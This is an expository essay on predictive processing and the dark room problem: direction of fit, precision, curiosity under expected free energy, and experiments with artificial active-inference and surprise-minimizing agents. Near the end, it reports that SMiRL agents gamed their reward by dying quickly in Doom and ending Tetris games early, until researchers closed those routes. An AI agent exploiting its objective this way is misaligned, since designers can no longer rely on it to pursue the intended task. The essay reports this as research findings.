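Acting and changing expectations can reduce free energy equally well, as the agent with the thermometer shows. It expected the heater to be off, and it reduced its free energy to 0.20 nats by switching the heater off. If it instead leaves the heater on and raises its model's probability that the heater is on from 0.1 to 0.9, a warm reading has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After the usual belief update, its free energy is again 0.20 nats.

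Sun and Firestone make the same point with the example of a glass of water. Clark treats a thirsty person's desire to drink as a prediction that she is drinking now, which produces errors until she drinks. But the errors would also stop if she predicted that she would not drink, which may well be easier than finding water.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit: a belief should match the world, while a desire is a reason to make the world match it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should change her mind, but if she wants there to be milk, she has a reason to go to the shop. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, apply the distinction to unconscious processes too, so it doesn't require anyone to put beliefs and desires into words.

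On the traditional theory, called Humean after David Hume, an action needs both a desire and a belief. A person drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. Predictive processing replaces both with predictions. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) write in *Controlled Optimism* that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". The theory therefore has to explain when an agent revises a prediction to fit the world and when it keeps the prediction and changes the world to fit it.

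Klein argued in *What do predictive coders want?* that predictive coding has no good explanation for why an agent acts instead of changing its expectations. In his view, the proposals for deriving motivation from predictive coding either don't fit how creatures behave or require an infeasible amount of computation. He thinks the free-energy principle might avoid these problems, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of real creatures.

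Klein also relays the worry that people who pursue a goal by predicting they have already reached it would have to hallucinate the goal in order to move toward it, which he calls absurd. This would follow if, as some predictive processing theorists hold, people perceive whatever their brain's best current hypothesis predicts. Predictions about actions, such as "when I am thirsty, I drink", avoid the problem because an agent can make them while correctly seeing that its glass is still full.

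### Predictions that no evidence can change

If an agent could not revise its prediction that it drinks when thirsty, it could remove the prediction error only by drinking. Sun and Firestone consider this solution and, following Klein, reject it. People go without when they learn that the water is unsafe, keep a religious fast or stage a hunger strike, and they seem to do so by revising this prediction.

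One could write the exceptions into the prediction: "I drink when I am thirsty, unless the water is unsafe, or I am fasting, or ...". Sun and Firestone ask how the exceptions got there, since nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals and experience isn't supposed to alter the prediction. With enough exceptions, the prediction would also just describe what people do.

Klein took the argument further in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). According to *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024), he argues that predictions must resist revision to cause action, but must be open to revision for people to learn that something is no longer worth doing. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't provide both, because a long period of thirst without water would count as evidence against the prediction that one drinks when thirsty.

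An expectation firm enough to keep an agent searching for water can also persist when it should change. Suppose the agent's expectation rests on the equivalent of 100 thirsts, 99 of which ended in drinking, so the probability of drinking is 0.99. After 100 more thirsts in a desert, all without a drink, the probability falls to 99/200, or about 0.50, and the agent is losing its expectation of water. If the expectation rests on 10,000 thirsts, 9,900 of which ended in drinking, the same 100 dry ones lower the probability only to 0.98, so the agent keeps searching. But the expectation would also stay at 0.98 if the agent had gone without those drinks because someone had poisoned the well, and in that case it would be better off without the expectation.

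A defender could give the agent a richer model. If the agent firmly expects to be healthy and learns that the well makes people ill, it can infer that it won't drink there, and nobody has to list the exceptions in advance. That seems a good answer for the poisoned well, but it relies on a more general expectation that resists revision, and a hunger striker knowingly gives up her health as well as food.

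Klein offers a Humean alternative. He builds on the philosopher David Lewis's remark that "Any values can go with any credences" (credences are degrees of belief). Someone who learns that the tap water is contaminated can come to prefer bottled water without changing her other beliefs.

### Optimism and precision

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that resistance to evidence is a matter of degree. In their account, creatures are optimists who predict good outcomes for themselves, such as adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, with more confidence than the evidence warrants. Precision determines whether they update a prediction or act to fulfill it.

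Suppose an agent expects its energy level to be 10 on some scale, while signals from its body indicate 4. If its uncertainty about each number follows a bell curve, the best estimate under Bayes' rule is the average of the two, weighted by precision. If the expectation is 19 times as precise as the signal, the estimate is (19 × 10 + 4) / 20 = 9.7. The agent has barely changed its expectation, and the gap of 5.7 between the estimate and the signal will close only if it eats. If the signal is 19 times as precise as the expectation, the estimate is 4.3, and the gap of 0.3 gives the agent little reason to act.

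Some of this precision is innate, particularly for predictions about the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the rest often comes from repeating an action until it is a habit, or from adopting the expectations of parents and friends. The order of priority can change. They explain the hunger striker by saying that her social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than the ones about her stomach. Precision can also fall. A child who thinks she is brilliant at math and discovers that she is not very good at it may lower her expectation, which changes it from a goal into a belief.

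As evidence, they cite placebo studies, in which people who expect pain relief tend to get it. The effects reach the spinal cord and vary with how confident people are. This shows that an expectation can change the body, but not that it can make someone get up and look for food. They also mention that depression seems to go together with greater realism and less motivation. We would expect this if optimism motivates people, but also if depressed people simply want less.

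Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), ask how far the optimism has to extend. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room", in which a drip and a thermostat keep the body in perfect condition. Every bodily prediction comes true there, but people would probably still leave. Sun and Firestone accept that an agent might leave if it also confidently expected to see its friends and go hiking. But these expectations are largely learned, so they would fade in the room as the street learner's did.

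The agent with the energy scale eats because it estimates its energy at 9.7, so it believes it is almost full when it most needs food. Yon and colleagues describe precision as zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. A prediction that works as a desire therefore can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence. This implies that people don't perceive their own movements accurately until they finish them, but someone reaching for an object can watch her hand and correct its path if something unexpectedly disturbs it.

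Yon and colleagues conclude that some levels of the brain, but not all, might work without distinguishing belief from desire. They also cite drug addiction, where people crave a substance they don't expect to enjoy. This seems weaker evidence, because a defender could say that the addict makes separate predictions about taking the drug and about enjoying it. The reaching movement is harder to explain this way, because the agent would have to predict two positions for the same hand at once.

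It is also unclear what sets the precision. Junker and colleagues warn that if people can adjust it whenever the situation calls for it, the theory in effect includes a second agent inside the first, with its own motives. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, still find a similar reply compelling, one that starts from the idea that certain predictions have priority in the brain's hierarchy. This kind of reply needs an explanation of where the priorities come from that doesn't mention what the person wants.

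### Expecting to drink too much

People often make predictions that they hope will turn out false. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who predicts that she will drink too much on an evening out, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If people act to make their predictions come true, she should drink more instead, and her friends, having heard the prediction, should buy her more drinks. By the same logic, someone who foresees a stock-market crash should try to cause one, and a voter who expects her candidate to lose should campaign for the opponent.

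Precision deals with some of these cases. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, whether a prediction drives action depends partly on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the outcome. A small investor can't crash the market, so she can do nothing to make her prediction come true, and the voter can do almost nothing.

Drinking too much is easy, however, and her prediction that she will do so may be very precise. If 19 of her last 20 evenings out ended that way, she has good reason to be confident, and repetition is supposed to be one way predictions gain precision. The theory then implies that she will order another drink. That may be right about some heavy drinkers, but it is wrong about a woman who deliberately left most of her cash at home. A defender could say that she expects a clear head in the morning with even greater precision, but precision can't mean confidence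 here, because she has just predicted the opposite. It would have to mean how strongly an expectation drives her, however likely she thinks the outcome is, and that is very close to what people ordinarily mean by desire.

Sun and Firestone consider two other explanations. Perhaps she doesn't know what she really predicts, but they find that degree of self-ignorance implausible. Or perhaps she predicts that she will either drink too much or take steps to prevent it. They object that it is hard to say which alternatives belong in such a prediction, and that this explanation doesn't cover people who expect the worst and do nothing about it.

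The second idea does better if she makes a separate prediction for each plan. Suppose she has a 0.8 chance of drinking too much if she takes plenty of cash and a 0.2 chance if she takes only a little. Her preference prior gives 0.05 to drinking too much and 0.95 to not doing so. (The numbers are invented.) She picks the plan with the lower KL divergence from her preferences. Taking plenty of cash scores

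0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95) = 1.91 nats

Taking only a little cash scores 0.14, so she leaves most of it at home, even though she knows what would happen if she took more.

Now suppose she has only one distribution, which she uses both to predict the evening and to choose what to do. She usually takes plenty of cash, so it assigns a probability of 0.8 to drinking too much. Taking plenty of cash matches this perfectly and scores 0, while taking only a little scores 0.83, so she fills her wallet. Sun and Firestone say the theory predicts this behavior, which results from using the same distribution for both purposes. Raising the distribution's precision would only make her more determined to take plenty of cash.

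### Can a predictive mind have desires?

Many current models already keep the two distributions separate. Junker and colleagues argue that predictive processing has split into two theories without most people noticing. One, which they call optimistic predictive processing, relies on stubborn predictions of good outcomes. They count the 2009 mountain-car paper as an example. Its agent first learned the correct sequence in a controlled setting, where it could not intervene. When the researchers then let it act, it made its observations repeat what it had learned.

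The other theory, preference predictive processing, dates from a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues that introduced expected free energy. Agents of this kind choose among plans partly in the way that the woman with the cash did. They usually store what they know in tables of numbers. Matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, matrix B gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each plan, and matrix C holds the preferred outcomes. In the standard versions, observations change A and B but not C. (Some agents do learn their preferences.)

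Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world in which everything turns out to be blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere and records this in its matrix A, but its matrix C still encodes a preference for red. They conclude that C encodes a desire, because it guides action and does not change when the agent's beliefs do. On this view, a predictive mind can be Humean, with desires distinct from its beliefs.

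In their textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that a preference becomes a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter, so prior belief replaces value. Junker and colleagues answer that being a "belief" in this technical sense doesn't determine a state's direction of fit, which depends on how the agent uses that state.

The agent expects to see red almost never but prefers to see it almost always, and no single probability can express both. A defender of the reduction might say that C is a belief held with unlimited precision, which would explain why C never changes but would not resolve this conflict. Applying the expectation of blue to particular places and the expectation of red to life in general would not resolve it either. In a consistent model, what the agent expects in general must be an average of what it expects in particular places, and it has found blue in all of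 them.

Junker and colleagues say that once predictive processing accepts desires, it resembles reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which have always represented probability and value separately. In their view, its supporters have to choose between explaining everything with one kind of state and explaining all of motivation. The free-energy principle is compatible with either choice if it is only the claim that living systems behave as if they were minimizing free energy, because that claim leaves open whether the mechanism inside contains desires.

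In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (2019), Baltieri and Buckley study the problem with a simulated agent. They attribute it mainly to an assumption from traditional computational theories of the mind, that an agent should have an accurate model of its world. In *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), they had built an agent that steers by light and behaves adaptively, even though its model bears little resemblance to its surroundings.

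If an expectation was never meant to be accurate, a mismatch is no reason to revise it. A thermostat setting of 20 degrees in a cold house isn't a mistaken estimate of the temperature. Giving some of a simple agent's expectations the direction of fit of a desire therefore explains why it acts instead of updating them. This explanation is less helpful for the woman who went out for the evening, because she needed both an accurate forecast of her own drinking and a standard to compare it with.

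### What engineers do

Designers of active inference agents usually avoid the question of when to update and when to act by giving the agent a separate calculation for each. As Da Costa and colleagues describe it, minimizing variational free energy keeps the agent's model consistent with past observations, while minimizing expected free energy makes future observations consistent with the preferences in its model. An agent of this kind can conclude that it is hungry and still prefer not to be, and its learning rule doesn't let it give up that preference.

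In these agents, desires reduce to predictions only in notation. Both are written as probability distributions, but the agent learns its predictions from observation and gets its desires from its designer. This doesn't prove that brains work the same way, but it does mean the success of such agents is no evidence that a mind can manage without desires.

In the dark room, this separation gives the agent two different scores. The learner from the street had only its learned expectations, so it got used to the dark. An agent that also has a preference prior can learn the room just as thoroughly, but if that prior gives the dark a probability of 0.01, its thousandth look at the dark still scores 4.61 nats against the prior, the same as the first. The agent has to leave the room to lower that score.

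## Does curiosity take the agent out of the room?

An agent whose preference prior gives the dark a probability of 0.01 leaves the room because evolution or a designer gave it an aversion to the dark. The other main reply to the dark room problem tries to explain why even an agent without this aversion would leave. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences*, a letter answering Sun and Firestone, that an agent that plans ahead will leave because it can learn something outside. Going out may increase its prediction error at first, but what it learns lets it predict better later. To keep surprise low in the future, they write, "an agent needs to be a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present".

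Their argument depends on expected free energy, the score by which active inference agents rank plans. An agent can't calculate ordinary free energy for next week, because the formula needs an observation and next week's observations don't exist yet. So it averages over the observations that it expects a plan to produce. In its most common form, the score is

G = - expected information gain - expected log preference

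and the agent picks the plan with the lowest G. Log preference is the logarithm of an observation's probability under the preference prior, so the second term is the average surprise of the plan's observations, scored against the agent's preferences. Information gain is the KL divergence of the agent's belief about hidden states after an observation from its belief before it. An observation that leaves every belief as it was has an information gain of zero.

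### Two views outside

Suppose an agent in a dark room can make three observations: darkness, a view of the sea and a view of a car park. Only one of the views is really out there. The agent thinks them equally likely, and one look would settle the matter. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

If the agent's preferences are flat, each observation has a probability of 1/3 and a surprise of ln 3 = 1.10 nats. If the agent stays, it sees the dark and learns nothing, so its surprise minus its information gain is 1.10. If it leaves, whatever it sees also has a surprise of 1.10, but looking takes it from even odds to certainty, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69. The difference is 0.41, which is lower than the 1.10 for staying, so the agent leaves.

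| Preferences (dark, sea, car park) | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving, view unknown | Cost of leaving, view known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

The agent in the bottom row stays in the dark room. Its preference for the dark is eight times its preference for either view, so it would leave only for an information gain above ln 8 = 2.08 nats. To gain that much from a single look, it would have to identify the real view from among more than eight equally likely ones.

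The last column shows what happens once the agent knows the view. With flat preferences, it is indifferent between staying and leaving. The agent in the middle row goes out once, sees the sea, and then returns to the dark for good, because it likes the dark slightly better and has nothing left to learn. In an unchanging world, then, curiosity draws the agent out only until it has learned the view, and after that its preferences determine where it stays. If the view changed from time to time, the agent's uncertainty would grow again and it would come out for another look.

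### What counts as learning

Information gain is different from surprise. Every frame of television static is highly surprising, but a viewer who knows that the pixels are random learns nothing from it. An agent that sought out unpredictable observations would keep watching static, a failure known as the curiosity trap. Minimizing expected free energy in the form above avoids this trap as long as the agent knows that the static is random.

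Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, distinguish curiosity about the current state of the world (is there milk in my tea?) from curiosity about how the world works (what does milky tea taste like?). They simulated a rat choosing between a maze arm with a small, certain reward and one with a large reward of unknown probability. The rat at first favored the risky arm because trying it would reveal the odds. If it had already been certain that the odds were even, it might have avoided that arm.

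People also seem to seek something between monotony and noise. In a discussion under his blog post *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, Clark describes experiments by Kidd and colleagues in which infants of seven and eight months watched sequences of events. The infants were most likely to look away when the events were either very surprising or very predictable. This is evidence against the idea that infants simply seek the least surprising input. It fits an interest in learning, but it doesn't show that the interest comes from minimizing surprise. Clark suggests that evolution and experience give us habits of seeking novelty, which would make curiosity one more thing that creatures like us are built to do.

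### Does minimizing surprise require curiosity?

Seth and colleagues say that the information terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism, instead of being bolted on ad hoc". They cite *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) for the mathematics, which Seth's three co-authors on the letter, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, wrote. But that paper argues that exploration does not follow directly from minimizing free energy into the future.

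The usual case for expected free energy, as the paper reconstructs it, is that an agent that minimizes free energy must choose its plans in the same way, or it would not be such an agent. It must therefore expect itself to pick the plans that will lead to the lowest free energy. Millidge and colleagues object that this doesn't say which formula measures the free energy of a future that hasn't happened. They set two requirements. The formula should measure how far the agent's belief after an observation is from its model, as ordinary free energy does, and it should never be lower than the expected surprise. They propose the free energy of the future:

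FEF = average of [ln q(s|o) - ln p(o, s)]

Here q(s|o) is the belief about the hidden state after the observation, and p is the agent's model with its preferences built in. Expected free energy differs only in using q(s), the belief before the observation, in place of q(s|o), and this reverses the sign of the information term. The free energy of the future equals the expected inaccuracy of the model plus the information gain. An agent that minimizes this sum tries to get what it prefers while changing its beliefs as little as possible.

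The agent with flat preferences shows the difference. The sea is out there only half of the time, so for it to turn up a third of the time overall, the model must give it a probability of 2/3 when it is there. The same goes for the car park. Leaving therefore has an inaccuracy of -ln(2/3) = 0.41 and an information gain of 0.69, for a total of 1.10. Staying has an inaccuracy of 1.10 and no information gain. The totals are equal, so the agent now has no reason to leave. Subtracting the information gain from the total for leaving gives its expected free energy, 0.41. Millidge and colleagues show that this relation always holds, and conclude that the information term is in expected free energy "by construction".

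Because expected free energy is normally lower than expected surprise, an agent can reduce its expected free energy while its surprise goes up. In the middle row of the table, for example, going out for its one look lowers the agent's expected free energy from 0.92 to 0.51 but raises its average surprise from 0.92 to 1.20.

Seth and colleagues could reply that the single look is too short a test, since they claim that curiosity reduces surprise in the long run. It often does. Suppose there is food in one of two arms of a maze, and a rat's preference prior gives 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. If the rat guesses, its average final surprise is 1.20 nats. If it first looks at a sign that shows which arm has the food, its final surprise is 0.11 nats. A rat that minimized only its final surprise would look at the sign without any bonus for information, provided it could foresee that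 it would act on what it read.

But this rat is curious only about things that help it get what it prefers. The agent in the dark room gains nothing from knowing about the sea, yet minimizing expected free energy makes it leave anyway. Seth and colleagues' verbal argument supports useful curiosity, while their formula rewards learning whether or not the agent can use what it learns. Millidge and colleagues say that properly deriving the best exploration would probably require modeling both learning itself and several connected time steps, which they leave for later work.

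Millidge and colleagues don't object to using expected free energy in practice, but they offer a replacement with the same information term, the free energy of the expected future. This is the KL divergence of what the agent expects to happen from what it would like to happen, taken over observations and hidden states together. In 2021 the group, now including Seth, traced the information term to the entropy that such divergences reward. The entropy of the expected observations is the sum of the information gain and the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. An objective that rewards all of this entropy therefore rewards randomness as well as learning, so the replacement could attract an agent to static. An objective that only minimizes surprise favors low entropy, so it discourages both.

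This account gives curiosity a clear source, the decision to match a whole distribution of preferred futures, but minimizing surprise doesn't require that decision.

### Attempts to derive the information term

Friston had already offered a derivation from physics in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), arguing that expected free energy is an *upper* bound on the surprise of a future state. This bound and the result above concern different quantities, though they seem opposed. Friston's bound applies to the system's own internal and active states as it settles toward its characteristic condition, while Millidge and colleagues score observations against preferences. They think the derivation from physics moves the difficulty, because it leaves unexplained why an agent should minimize the physical quantity it starts from.

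*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) tries to derive the different formulas for expected free energy from one root definition. If that works, it shows how the formulas are related, but the root definition also needs a justification. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) states more openly that planning emerges "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy". On this description, the agent minimizes expected free energy because its model assumes that it will.

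The most developed repair comes from a group in Eindhoven. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in a later paper of the same title, keep ordinary variational free energy as the only objective and change the model. Alongside the preference prior they add "epistemic priors", which make certain plans and observations more probable in advance:

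- Plans gain probability if they leave the future state open.
- States gain probability if their observations are predictable.
- Observations gain probability if they teach the agent about the unknown parameters of its model.

With these additions, minimizing variational free energy amounts to minimizing expected free energy plus a cost for complexity.

If we treat the unknown view as a parameter, we can easily calculate the last of these priors for the dark room. Its weight is the exponential of the information gain, so an outside view that would settle the question has a weight of exp(0.69) = 2, and the dark has a weight of 1. The agent leaves because its model now assigns twice the probability to informative observations. This is the same method as giving the agent an expectation of light, except that the expectation is about learning and changes automatically as the agent learns. The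 theorem shows that surprise minimization can accommodate curiosity, but the designer still has to build it in.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the priors in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that showed which arm held it. Across 200 runs, agents with the priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Agents without them never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time.

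A second maze contained something close to a dark room, a safe place that gave a reward of 0.33 and had no exit. The right goal was worth 1 and the wrong goal -1. Agents that minimized plain free energy with a preference prior ended up in the safe place in all 200 runs. Agents with a standard correction for planning under uncertainty still ended up there 64% of the time. Agents with the epistemic priors visited the cue and reached the right goal every time.

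The experiments support a narrower claim than Nuijten and colleagues' conclusion that the priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking. In the T-maze, the agents' plans could depend on where they were, but not on what the cue would tell them. An agent that could plan to go wherever the cue pointed would have had reason to visit the cue for the reward alone. In a third environment, a grid with a hidden key and a locked door, agents with the priors and agents with only the planning correction both succeeded 89% of the time. Agents there came across the information they needed while moving around.

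*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to agents that are learning more of their model. It adds a separate planning correction, because free energy otherwise rewards an agent for choosing actions at random.

### An agent that needed the opposite rule

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* shows that an information term in the score doesn't guarantee exploration, because the conventional rule would keep its agent in predictable surroundings. The agent stores its world model as a graph and strengthens the connections that led to correct predictions. During an initial "wandering phase", the agent has no task, and its preference prior is its model's prediction, averaged over its possible actions.

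With this choice, the expected free energy of an action becomes the KL divergence of the action's predicted result from the agent's average prediction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent is equally likely to sit down, lie down or go out. Sitting and lying both lead to the dark, and going out leads to either view with equal probability. On average, the agent predicts the dark with probability 2/3 and each view with probability 1/6. Sitting has an expected free energy of ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41, and going out has ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The score includes a reward for uncertain outcomes, but the preference for predictable ones outweighs it, so the conventional rule makes the agent sit down.

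Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, who designed the agent, interpret this divergence as information gain. They adjust a scaling parameter that converts expected free energy into the probability of each action. The parameter is normally negative, which makes actions with low expected free energy likely. During the wandering phase they make it positive, so the agent favors the actions with the *highest* expected free energy and goes out.

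The reversal is practical, but it is hard to present as a consequence of minimizing free energy. It also may not always produce learning, because the divergence measures how unusual an action's result is compared with the results of other actions. A rarely chosen action can therefore score highly even when the agent can already predict its result exactly.

### Favorite songs and a last trip

Sun and Firestone made three further objections to the curiosity reply in 2020. One was that Seth and colleagues never say how far ahead the agent looks. The horizon could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and if it can be chosen after the fact, the theory can fit almost any behavior. Designers set the horizon for artificial agents, and Nuijten and colleagues used four steps in the T-maze and twenty in the grid. But nobody has specified a horizon for people, so the objection holds for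 them. A longer horizon also doesn't always favor leaving the dark room. The learner from the street stayed outside when it considered only its next look, but went into the dark room when it planned a thousand looks ahead.

Sun and Firestone also point out that people replay favorite songs and reread poems they know well. A listener may notice something new on the second or third hearing, but probably won't on the hundredth. Expected free energy can still explain the hundredth, because its other term covers preferences and she may simply prefer that song. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on preferences rather than curiosity. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail, but reply that the free-energy principle is a framework for producing testable models, such as models of eye movements. Sun and Firestone answer that such models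 don't address the dispute, which was over why people do the things that make their lives worth living.

Their remaining case is a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. The argument that curiosity reduces surprise in the long run doesn't explain why she goes, because she has little time left for better predictions to make up for the surprise of the trip. The formula explains her choice better because it gives full weight to what she will learn, even if she dies the week after. But it does so only by treating information as valuable in itself, and Millidge and colleagues could not derive that part of the formula from minimizing surprise.

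## What do artificial agents do when they are built to minimize surprise?

Researchers have been building agents that minimize surprise, or something close to it, since at least 2009. Most of these agents drive up hills, play Tetris or shoot monsters rather than sit in the dark, though a few have learned to hide or to die as quickly as possible. What an agent does depends largely on where its expectations come from and whether it has anywhere quiet to go.

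### Expectations from a designer

The mountain-car agent that Friston and colleagues built in 2009 learned its expectations in a world the researchers had altered for its training. They added forces that depended on the car's position and speed, and tuned them until a car with no driver would back up one slope, roll forward and come to rest at the parking spot high on the other. The agent then spent 16 trials in this world, unable to act. In each trial, a random push moved the car, and the agent sensed the forces carrying it back to the spot. By the end it had learned roughly how these forces worked, so it expected to arrive at the parking spot wherever it started.

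For the test, the researchers removed the helpful forces and let the agent use its weak engine. The agent now had to produce the motion it expected. The car backed away from its goal, gathered speed, climbed the hill and parked, then kept applying a little power to avoid sliding down. A simulated wind hardly affected it, because the agent didn't expect wind and acted to cancel its effects.

The researchers then made the agent's expectations about its own motion less precise. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more speed than it needed. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the hill, and in the end gravity kept it there. Friston and colleagues compare this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease. Staying at the bottom is also the closest the experiment comes to a dark room, and the agent did so while still minimizing free energy and with the same destination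 in its model.

They also switched off the agent's learning during the test, although they say it would be interesting to see it adapt. The test therefore doesn't show how long its expectations would have lasted. An agent that kept learning would have gathered evidence that nothing in this world carries cars uphill.

Later designers usually specify the preference prior directly, so they have to decide how much to put in it. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) compares a sparse prior, which favors only the goal, with an informed prior, which also favors squares on the way there. In the paper's small example maze, an agent with the informed prior can find its way by planning four steps ahead, while one with the sparse prior has to plan the whole eight-step route.

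Suppose a maze has 20 squares, and a sparse prior assigns a probability of 0.81 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other squares. If the goal is eight steps away and the agent looks only four steps ahead, every square it can foresee has the same surprise, 4.61 nats. Its preferences therefore give it no reason to leave its corner, even though the designer wants it at the goal. Curiosity might still get it moving.

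The number of possible plans grows rapidly as an agent looks further ahead. With eight possible actions and 15 steps, it must compare about 35 trillion plans. Paul and colleagues avoid this by working backward from the end, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. They tested an agent with a sparse prior and an 80-step horizon on larger grids, over 100 runs with different random seeds. It did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its world, and better when the goal moved every ten episodes. In its first few episodes, it took longer to reach the goal than an agent moving at random, which Paul and colleagues attribute to exploration.

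Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, studied the choice of prior more systematically. Their agents had four moves to get from one corner of a 3×3 grid to the opposite corner. Only six of the 256 possible sequences of moves get there. A "hard" prior puts nearly all the probability on a single square, while a "soft" prior spreads it out according to distance from the goal. Some agents also had goal shaping, which means that the prior changed from step to step so that each step had its own target. The researchers trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

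| Preference prior | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onward |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Learned more slowly, and some still failed now and then after the seventeenth episode |
| Soft, without goal shaping | Learned slowly, got much worse around episode 50, then recovered so that at least 60% succeeded in most episodes |
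| Hard, without goal shaping | Much the same, with a smaller drop around episode 50 but slightly less success overall |

The soft agents were at the goal 15% of the time, only slightly more than the hard agents, at 14.2%. These figures seem to be shares of all time steps. If so, the maximum is 20%, because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of an episode's five steps.

The agents with goal shaping learned less about how their moves worked than the agents without it, which eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make the agents without goal shaping more robust if something blocked a path.

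They also found that agents without goal shaping sometimes rated plans that fail above plans that work. Their explanation is that a vague forecast can have a lower KL divergence from the prior than a confident forecast of being on the wrong square. As an example with invented numbers that ignores information gain, suppose a hard prior gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A plan that the agent knows will reach the goal passes through three other squares first. It scores 4.61 for each of those and 0.08 for the goal, for a total of 13.9, where lower is better. If the agent has hardly ever tried another plan and thinks all nine squares are equally likely at every step, that plan scores 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total, so it looks better. With goal shaping, the prior favors the right square at each step, so the good plan scores only 0.33 in total and ranks above the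 untried one.

The agent tends to correct this mistake, because it learns where the plan leads by trying it. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the explicit one in expected free energy. The implicit drive comes from the entropy that the KL divergence rewards, so an agent that minimized only its average surprise would not have it.

None of these agents went to a corner and stayed there, but no designer had given them a prior that favored doing so. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying the prior "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". If the hard prior had favored the starting corner at every step, the same method would have kept the agent there.

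### Expectations from the last few minutes

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did without a designer's preferences. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, and its agent is much like the learner from the street, because it expects whatever it has seen so far. In outline, an episode goes like this:

1. The agent starts with a model based on nothing but its starting state.
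2. It acts and observes the new state of the world. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that its model gave to that state, which is the surprise with its sign flipped.
3. It refits the model to everything it has seen in the episode, including the new state.
4. It chooses its next action on the basis of the current state, the model and the time elapsed, and returns to step 2.

Over many episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward. Because the policy takes the model into account, the agent can learn to accept surprise now if that makes later states more familiar.

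In the Tetris experiment, the board had 40 squares, and the model recorded how often each one had been filled. Suppose every square has been empty 90% of the time. The agent earns a reward of 40 × ln 0.9 = -4.2 for an empty board and 30 × ln 0.9 + 10 × ln 0.1 = -26.2 for a board with ten filled squares. Pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, so it can keep the board nearly empty only by completing rows, which then disappear.

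After training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing games, though it was never rewarded for playing well. It did as well as an agent that Berseth and colleagues had trained on the real objective. Agents that sought novelty got worse with training because they built new patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. In two scenarios from the video game *Doom*, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it.

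In another test, enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room that they couldn't enter. The room's doors changed position between episodes, so looking for them increased the agent's surprise at first. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, and its surprise was much lower later in the episode. Seeking a quiet room was sensible in this building because it gave the agent shelter from the enemies.

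Some of the agents found that ending the game was an easier way to avoid surprise. An appendix to the paper reports that in *Doom* they learned to die as soon as possible, because a new game took them back to a familiar starting position. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked the pieces into one tower to end the game. Ending early also limits total surprise, because a player that is out of the game adds no more, like the starving agent in the dark room. If each board adds at least 4.2 nats, a game of 10 boards could total as little as 42, while one of 500 boards would total at least 2,100.

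Berseth and colleagues dealt with the Tetris problem by clearing the board after each loss and letting the episode continue, with the old boards still in the agent's model. The agent therefore played well partly because the researchers had closed off this escape. The robot results seem more robust. With fixed-length episodes, agents still learned to fall less often in the cliff and pedestal tasks, although the treadmill task became hard to learn.

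### The same reward in a calm world

Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that get worse if the agent does nothing. They call these worlds unstable, and argue that the real world is unstable too. In a static world, they say, SMiRL "may trivially find low entropy policies". If the Tetris pieces stopped falling, the best policy would be to leave the board alone, since each identical board would be less surprising than the last.

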